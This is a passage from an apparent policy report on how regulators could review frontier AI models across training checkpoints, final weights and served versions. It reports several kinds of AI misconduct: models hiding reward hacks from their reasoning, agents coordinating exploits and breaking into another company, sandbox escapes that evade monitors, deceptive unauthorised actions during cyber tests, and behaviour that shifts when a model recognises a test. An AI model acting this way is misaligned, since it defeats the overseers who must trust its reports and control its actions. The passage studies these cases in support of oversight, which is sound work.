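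These objections are strong against approving a future model on the basis of its plan, but much weaker against approving the conditions in which the developer will train it. Before a run begins, an inspector can check whether the computers block outgoing traffic, who has the authority to stop training, and how often the developer will test the model. Many of Anthropic's improvements after the incidents were of this kind. It added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment, moved risky tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to verify their settings before every evaluation. A regulator could require such precautions in advance. Its permission would mean only that the training itself was acceptably safe, and the developer would still need a separate review before release.

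### What the records of a run can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers read this text, often called the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. A model that loses points for mentioning a shortcut may keep taking it but stop mentioning it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought.

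Google observed this effect in a training run that went wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words connected with hacking fell by 61%, while features of its answers that usually accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

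In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking. But the run was small, and Google did not use it in any production model, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

A tester who had only the finished model from that run could easily have misjudged it, because its reasoning contained much less talk of cheating, which would normally be a good sign. Someone with the training records could have seen that the penalty depended on the reasoning, and would have known to trust the reasoning less.

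Similar errors have affected models that people use. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* summarises Anthropic's disclosures. About 8% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the reward. The same fault had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. A separate fault affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

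Redwood Research thinks that an inspector who looked at 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one faulty episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. If 0.01% are faulty, the chance is about 1%, and an inspector would need about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding one. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic check, in which engineers change only the reasoning and see whether the reward changes.

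The records also matter for the three days of training that Anthropic threw away. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the bad behaviour and changed the environments to prevent the model from learning it again. The final weights do not come from the discarded version, so nobody could discover the episode by examining them. A reviewer would still want to know about it, because it showed that some of Anthropic's training tasks encouraged cheating.

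Anthropic later tested how much such tasks could matter by training a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that its reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The experiment used a far higher concentration of faulty tasks than an ordinary run would, so it doesn't show how much harm a few of them cause.

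The developer decides what to log, and people can misread the logs. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. An outside reviewer could compare the logs with the chip time used, or ask the developer to repeat a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint and see whether the result is similar. Both checks depend on the developer keeping the necessary files, so a regulator would have to require this before the run started.

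### The limits of screening training data

A reviewer could try to prevent problems by inspecting the training data before the model learns from it. With as much data as the K2 project's 21.6 terabytes, software would have to do most of the reading. It can find prohibited documents and many broken tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, states that the company found and fixed many faults in its training environments before using them. The check missed some faulty environments, and Anthropic had not measured how effective it was.

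Other problems appear only in the dataset as a whole. Anthropic describes "proxy misalignment", in which every example looks harmless but an unbalanced collection teaches the model a bad general habit. For example, a dataset might contain thousands of sensible refusals of dangerous requests but too few examples of helping with harmless ones. A reviewer could approve every example, and the trained model could still refuse far too many requests.

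Someone might also deliberately try to get harmful data past a screen. In the same report, Anthropic acknowledges that, despite its precautions, it cannot definitively rule out data poisoning, the intentional corruption of training data. An attacker who could submit examples to the screen without limit could rewrite each rejected example until some harmful ones passed.

Screening remains useful against accidental bad data, which does not adapt to the screen, and the training faults at Google and Anthropic were accidents. It offers less protection when the writer of the data is trying to defeat it, and that writer may now be a model. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to generate data and assesses the risk that a model could poison its successors' training data. A reviewer would therefore need to know which model wrote the data and whether it had access to the screen.

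## Reviewing checkpoints before training is finished

Once training is under way, a reviewer can test a checkpoint instead of guessing the model's abilities from a plan. A checkpoint of Tern, for example, can attempt hacking exercises or answer questions about pathogens. But a thorough evaluation takes weeks, and developers often keep training a model until shortly before release. So either the developer freezes the model during the tests, or the reviewer tests a checkpoint that a later one will replace.

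Suppose Tern's reinforcement learning lasts 40 days, with the compute spread evenly, and the developer plans to release the model a week after it ends. A four-week review that finishes on release day must begin 21 days before reinforcement learning ends. The testers' copy therefore lacks 21/40 of the 6 × 10^25 FLOP used for reinforcement learning, or about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than half of Tern's reinforcement learning compute but less than a fifth of its total training compute.

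The developer could instead stop training and wait for the results, which would delay the release by three weeks. Even then, if the tests found a serious fault, the developer would probably repair it with more training, and the repaired model would be untested.

### How long testing takes

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is a European document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for an evaluation, for most systemic risks and most evaluation methods. In that time, testers have to design or adapt their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results.

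The American executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days, and a developer can offer less. The full 30 days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, just enough for one evaluation of the European length. That leaves almost no time to repair a fault and test again.

LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that an earlier draft of the order, which President Trump declined to sign in May, allowed a much longer window of 90 days. That would have left room for a full test, a repair and a second full test. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That is ten weekdays, half the European figure.

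Developers have given outside testers very different amounts of time with models before release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, used company documents and a survey to find the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had. It was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while xAI reported more than five weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the public release.

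### What American agencies test

Executive Order 14409 also lets a developer ask during development whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After the government's access window, a covered model goes to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together, partly to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

The result of an early consultation may not hold for the finished model, because a model's cyber abilities can improve with further training. Tern might score below the classified threshold at the end of pre-training and well above it after reinforcement learning. The order does not settle whether the developer would then have to consult again.

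The access window ends when the trusted partners receive the model. If they use it for a month before the public does, the developer has another month to change it. The version that officials tested could be two months older than the one most people use.

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details in a voluntary framework. They finished it by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. In September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, which published *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), sued for the text and related records. At the end of October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government's index lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early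 access to a covered model. The earliest message is from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the framework.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on a White House meeting in August. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees would have limited access to them.

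Strict limits on staff access could work as a freeze, since engineers can hardly retrain a model they cannot open. But they could train another copy, and the published accounts mention no rule against it. Even the companies may be unsure of the terms. They could not scan or photograph the final document at the meeting, according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026), so they are relying largely on memory.

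The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main AI testing unit, has been somewhat more open. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is compatible with a preference for near-final models if the developer removes only the classifiers, but a version without refusal training has different weights from the version users will get.

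Outsiders can rarely match a government test to a particular model version. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. The process is officially voluntary, but Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in June the government had effectively taken two Anthropic models off the market.

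### When the tested version was not the released one

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Some tests also used checkpoints that OpenAI went on to develop further. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models (The Decoder, *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure*). OpenAI could have supported its claim by running the same tests on both versions and publishing the scores, but neither side gave a measured difference.

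The following month, Anthropic published a stark example in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had examined an early snapshot that schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts, a fault that it reduced in later training. Apollo's tests typically told the model to pursue a goal above all else, so they would have exposed that fault clearly.

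Anthropic did not repeat Apollo's tests on the finished model. It concluded from its own, different assessments that the release behaved more like other widely used models. That may well be right, and the explanation is plausible. But the document gives no result for the released model to compare with its most alarming one, so a reader can't tell how much the deception fell.

Two cases from outside safety testing have figures for both the tested version and the released one. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a high rank on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The version Meta submitted, an experimental one tuned for conversation, ranked second. When LMArena later added the released version, it ranked 32nd. Meta had described its entry as experimental, but the two versions shared a name and much of their training,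 and many readers took the rank as evidence about the model they could download.

OpenAI's o3 changed between its preview in December 2024 and its release in April 2025. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples, the preview solved 75.7% of a hidden set within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The released model solved 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, OpenAI explained that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for products, and used less compute than the preview. OpenAI had also trained the preview on some of the public puzzles. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the weights.

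These gaps may not be typical of every release. People noticed them because they were large or embarrassing. Some developers do test the version they release. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that the version of Grok 4 it released was the same one that went through the final round of safety evaluations.

### Which results carry over

A reviewer who has tested an early checkpoint needs to know which findings still hold for a later one. Some changes in training probably make little difference, so discarding all earlier evidence at every new checkpoint would be wasteful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how much behaviour can change between checkpoints. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of o3 without safety training.

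The researchers wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developer wanted or what it believed would earn reward from its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. These are normally the same, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them. The researchers therefore made two copies of the same checkpoint and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

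The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, from about 300 runs in each condition.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that honesty scored well, and far less honest when it had learned the opposite. If a reviewer's test happened to signal that honesty would score well, the reviewer could have recorded an improvement during training. The early checkpoint showed little sign of how much the model's honesty would come to depend on its beliefs about the grader.

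Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped. In another set of tests, two checkpoints from the same lineage reasoned about the grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts, so counting such remarks would barely have distinguished them.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training. Its behaviour stayed flat or changed much less when the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership. A reviewer with only the early checkpoint would have had no obvious way to predict which finding would largely hold and which would become badly out of date.

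OpenAI's released o3 went through safety training, so these percentages do not describe it. The study also covers only one run, and the invented documents themselves changed how honest the model was. The study is strong evidence that such a shift can happen, but weak evidence about how often it does.

Findings that a model has an ability seem to carry over better. If an early checkpoint of Tern can break into a well-defended computer, a reviewer should presume that the release can too, unless new tests show otherwise. Later training may teach the model to refuse, but the ability often remains. If the early checkpoint fails, that result soon loses its value, because the remaining training may supply what was missing. The ARC-AGI scores show that measured ability can also fall, though a lower score may only mean that the model had less computing power to work with.

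Testing more checkpoints gives a better picture of a model's abilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, Anthropic tested six checkpoints, from an early one with little fine-tuning to the released model. Some did better on questions about weapons and others on hacking or working autonomously, so no single checkpoint had the highest score in every area. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and launch candidates of GPT-5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside testers sent Anthropic their initial findings so the company could try to reproduce them on the checkpoints and the final version. This directly addresses the gap in the Opus 4 case, although the developer still does the comparing.

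The European Code allows a developer to reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", but this phrase is too vague for a reviewer to decide which parts qualify. Elsewhere, the Code sets a more exact test for treating a new model as similarly safe to one that has already been fully assessed. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, apart from small increases that add no material risk. The new model must also have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

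An unfinished checkpoint would not normally qualify as the reference model under those rules. A reviewer could still use the three conditions to compare a tested checkpoint of Tern with the release. Tern would often fail the condition on scores, since further training is usually meant to raise them. The o3 run shows a different weakness, because the late checkpoint might have passed a quick honesty benchmark and still behaved much worse in a situation the benchmark did not include.

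A short repeat of the main tests on the release would catch large changes but would be less likely to catch rare ones. If Tern shows no sign of a dangerous behaviour in 300 runs, the behaviour's true rate could still be about 1%, since a behaviour with that rate has about a 5% chance of never appearing (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 10,000 instances. The rarer the behaviour, the more a reviewer has to rely on the longer tests of the earlier checkpoint, and the more it matters that the checkpoint and the release are alike.

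### Checks during development

All of this favours testing the release candidate, but there is also a case for testing earlier, because a model can be in use inside the company long before anyone outside sees it. Developers' staff use unreleased models for programming and research, and agents built on those models may have access to valuable code and data. OpenAI reported that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished only after it had deployed the model widely inside the company. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that outside tests of their models finished before wide internal deployment.

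OpenAI's escaped agents show how much can happen in that period. In July 2026, models from OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the incident back to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

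The European Code tries to cover this period with lighter evaluations. A developer that signs the Code commits to running them at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, and must describe and justify these points in its written safety framework. The developer can define the points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the computing power available for each answer, or the tools the model can use. The lighter evaluations can be automatic and do not have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, the developer has to look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

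Tern's developer might run automated hacking and biology tests at the end of pre-training and after every 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of four checks. It could add one check before opening the model to all its staff and another before connecting it to the internet. These extra checks matter because Tern can become more dangerous by gaining users or tools, even if its weights don't change.

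These checks don't require a freeze, so training can continue while the results come in. The developer can also compare each checkpoint with the one before. A sudden jump in hacking scores would be a reason to bring in specialists months before release, when there is still time to change the remaining training. In the o3 run, a series of tests revealed a trend that no single checkpoint could have shown.

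Checks during training also have a limit, because the developer chooses the trigger points, runs the tests and decides whether the results are worrying. Quick automatic tests are likely to miss a danger that an expert would need several days to find. The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, so a model that staff use for months beforehand might have had only the lighter tests, unless their results or an incident prompted something more. A regulator worried mainly about internal use would want wide staff access to trigger a full assessment.

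Testing can cause harm, particularly when the reviewer asks for a version without safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave two models internet access for cybersecurity evaluations and turned off important safety classifiers. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In response, the institute began building new network controls and live monitoring. An inspector who wants a raw checkpoint of Tern would need equally strong isolation in place before the first test.

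## Reviewing the final weights

When training ends, the developer chooses one checkpoint for release, so a reviewer no longer has to guess how the remaining training will change it. Of the candidates for the design under review, the final weights look most like an aircraft's type design. They are a finite list of numbers in a file, so an approval can specify exactly which weights it covers by naming the file.

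### A file with an exact identity

The approval would identify the file by its hash. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The chance that two given files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 2^256, or roughly 1 in 10^77. At a reading speed of two gigabytes a second, hashing the largest K2 model, which is 758 gigabytes, would take a little over six minutes.

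Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so a developer can give the hash to a regulator, or publish it, without revealing the model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registries in which developers would record a model's size, training compute, data and test results before release, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. If the entry included a hash, an inspector could check whether a file on the developer's servers was the registered one.

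Test results could include the same hash. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail. An unchanged hash is about the easiest such condition to check.

A rule based on hashes would need careful drafting, because saving the same parameters in a different file format changes the hash. The registered item should also include the code for the architecture and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because the weights are useless without them.

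### What each level of access can establish

Nobody can work out from Tern's weights what will make it fail, the way an engineer can calculate a wing's breaking load from its drawings. Each of the model's hundreds of billions of parameters takes part in computations on many different subjects, and none is labeled.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, helps reviewers somewhat. Researchers can read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, and find patterns that correspond to a topic or to a suspicion that the text is a test. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see how the behaviour changes. This gives good evidence about one mechanism but not a complete list of the model's mechanisms, so a reviewer who finds no pattern for deception may have missed one.

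Reviewers therefore have to run the model and test it, and the value of their tests depends on their access. If they can only send prompts and read the answers, they can show that Tern can do something, or that it sometimes does. Such tests are much weaker evidence of what Tern cannot do, because a refusal might come from a lack of ability, from refusal training or from a classifier that blocked the request.

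The next level adds activations and logits, which are the scores the model gives to every possible next token before it picks one. Suppose Tern refuses a dangerous request in all 300 runs. The logits might show that the first word of a helpful answer had a probability of one in a thousand, or of one in a billion. The 300 refusals would be unsurprising either way. But over a million such requests, Tern would start to comply about 1,000 times in the first case and almost never in the second. The reviewer would still have to generate the rest of those answers, since a model can start to comply and then refuse.

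With the full weights and permission to fine-tune them, a reviewer can change the model as well as observe it. If a little training on harmless examples turns refusals into competent answers, Tern already had the ability and its refusals concealed it. The reviewer can also work without the developer seeing the questions. The main drawback is the security risk, because an extra copy of the weights in a government building could be stolen. Reviewers can reduce that risk by working on the developer's own isolated machines, but this gives them less privacy from the developer.

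Even with full access, a reviewer has to trust the developer about some things, such as whether the file it handed over is the one it will release. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but can rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and judges that the top two are not yet feasible.

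### Versions with few safeguards

Reviewers often ask for a version with few safeguards to separate what a model can do from what it will usually do. Users may find ways around a safeguard, the developer may later relax it, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Developers have the same reason to test such a version. For its September release, Anthropic based its overall risk assessment on Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, and judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic then used that judgement when choosing the safeguards for Fable 5.1.

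Switching off the external safeguards does not remove refusals that are part of the weights. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a UK AI Security Institute experiment in which models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach). A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 still refused in 64% of runs with its safeguards off.

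The institute left refusals out of its results. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the remaining attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that could see only the model's actions. That rate is the better guide to what the model can do. The success rate over all runs, which better reflects how often the model does it, was about 16% if refusals were equally common in that sandbox.

To remove refusals properly, the developer has to train a helpful-only version, which has its own hash. A thorough review of Tern would need both this file and the release version. Reviewers would get a better estimate of Tern's dangerous abilities from the helpful-only version, but they would need the release version to measure how often Tern refuses or misbehaves. The approval could list both hashes and state which results came from which file.

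### Access under European law

The safety chapter of the European Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) applies to models, not to AI systems as such, but its recitals state that developers should consider the software likely to surround a model and the computing power available to it in use. Under the Code, developers should also give their evaluators suitable access, which can include activations, logits and the model version with the fewest safeguards.

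Signing the Code is voluntary and the developer organises the tests, but the AI Act also allows the European Commission to run its own. According to the Commission's page *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient. The office can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and a developer that refuses access faces a fine.

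Article 92 mentions access through an API (the connection that lets outside software query a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model among the things the Commission may ask for. Inspectors may also get any level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and may be able to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

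The regulation addresses some ways a developer could formally comply and still obstruct a test. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum speed, so a connection too slow for thousands of runs would not be enough. It can also make the developer stop logging the inspectors' work where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, since a developer that could read the test questions could train its next model to answer them correctly.

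The Commission's access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so it can't demand the weights in every case. A developer also doesn't need a completed evaluation before it releases a model. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

Britain's AI Security Institute depends much more on the developer's cooperation. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September the institute was left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time.

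### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in one of the UK institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found the ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

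A model can suspect it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure that by examining the model's internal activity during its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge model connected signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large these effects were, or whether they made the model look better or worse. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit results.

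Experiments on the size and direction of the effect have had mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one.

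*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that is compatible with OpenAI's result, though it seems at first to contradict it. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The results are compatible because the line also hinted at what the test was measuring. The experiment took only a couple of days and compared the models on a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

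Test awareness can therefore raise or lower a score, and one model's results don't reliably predict the next model's. Reading the chain of thought helps detect it only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers with internal access found that Anthropic's Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

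Access to activations allows a better check. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with being tested. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, while suppressing other signals, including random controls, had much smaller effects. A reviewer could use the same method to estimate how much a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test. The estimate could be too low, because the model may have other internal signals associated with being tested that researchers haven't found.

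Good behaviour in a test that the model can recognise as a test is fairly weak evidence about ordinary use. Bad behaviour deserves more weight, even if the model believes nothing in the test is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs in the July incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

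This problem affects tests of ability less when the model succeeds. If Tern breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the situation, but if it fails, it may have been holding back.

### Checking the model on the server

Suppose the reviewer approves Tern's file. Customers never see that file, only answers sent over the internet. The company serving Tern could be running a cheaper quantised build or a later version, or could have made a mistake in its software.

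Such differences are common even where nobody seems to be cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time on rough measures of how the model used tools. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that prevented its models from choosing the most likely next token for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got stray Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. A fault like that can occur even when the hash of the weights is correct.

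The simplest check is to hash the file on the server. This takes minutes and proves that the approved file is stored there, but not that the server used it to answer any particular customer.

Hardware attestation comes closer to proving this. Some chips have a protected area that records which software and data the machine has loaded, then signs the record with a secret key from the manufacturer. If the signed record includes the hash of Tern's weights, an inspector has good evidence that this machine loaded the approved file. The developer needs suitable chips and a lot of engineering work, but the model need not run much slower. The inspector has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key, though researchers have extracted keys from some chips. Each answer must also be linked to an attested machine, because otherwise the company could attest a few servers and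 send most customers to unattested ones.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular set of weights produced a particular output, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in the chip. The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proof. One system that Karvonen and colleagues discuss took 803 seconds to prove each forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of active parameters, proving an answer of that length from Tern would take about a year and a half.

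A regulator with its own copy of the weights can instead replay some of the answers. The same question may not produce the same words, however, because tiny rounding differences between computations can change which token comes next. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked its highest-scoring token.

The method in *DiFR* avoids this problem by sharing the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The verifier runs the finished answer through its trusted copy of the model and checks whether that copy would have produced each token. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The method detected a build quantised to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It adds no overhead for the company serving the model, and the verifier can process a finished answer several times faster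 than the model can write one. But it was worse at detecting small changes in settings when the company and the verifier used different chips.

Outsiders without the weights can use statistics. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the service, then compare how similar they are. The measure of similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two sources is:

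distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 9. The distance between the two groups is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The distance should be close to zero if both groups came from the same model. To judge whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the auditor shuffles the answers between the groups many times and checks how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

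With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a quantised or watermarked model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). A watermarked model leaves a hidden statistical mark in its text. The test was much less reliable when the reduction in precision was slight. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven of them differed from the weights Meta had published, though one or two honest services would have failed by chance at the 5% false alarm rate used in the simulations.

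A statistical difference does not prove that a service is more dangerous. A service could also pass the test and still be unsafe, because a company could serve a model that departs from the approved one only when a rare phrase appears, and ordinary prompts would almost certainly not reveal the difference. The test requires trustworthy reference answers, which for a closed model like Tern the regulator would have to collect during its review and keep.

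### Published weights

Publishing the weights makes these checks easier. Anyone can hash a download, replay answers or produce reference samples, which is why Gao and colleagues could audit Llama services without Meta's help. But the developer loses control of the weights at release, and users can then remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning without telling anyone.

An approval that covered only the published file would therefore miss most of the risk, so the reviewer also has to consider what a capable person could turn the file into. If Tern refused nearly every dangerous request as published but answered most of them after a week of cheap fine-tuning, the decision whether to publish should rest on the second result.

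OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they were most worried about misuse. The modified model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, the modified model may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

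The study design was sound, since OpenAI's researchers had more skill and computing power than most people who would misuse the model. But they covered only two subjects in a limited time, and others can keep working on the same file for years with better methods and tools. A regulator can reverse its decision on a closed model by ordering the developer to switch the model off. The regulator has no similar remedy for published weights, so it should want a wider margin of safety before approving them.

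Comparing a release with models that are already public is reasonable up to a point. If equally capable weights are freely available, blocking one more set protects very little. But every release raises the baseline for comparison. Ten developers could each add a small amount of dangerous ability and truthfully report that their model was only slightly more capable than the last. Aviation regulators faced the same problem with cumulative changes to aircraft. A reviewer of open weights could handle it similarly, by measuring each release against a fixed level of ability as well as against its latest competitor.

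## Reviewing the deployed system

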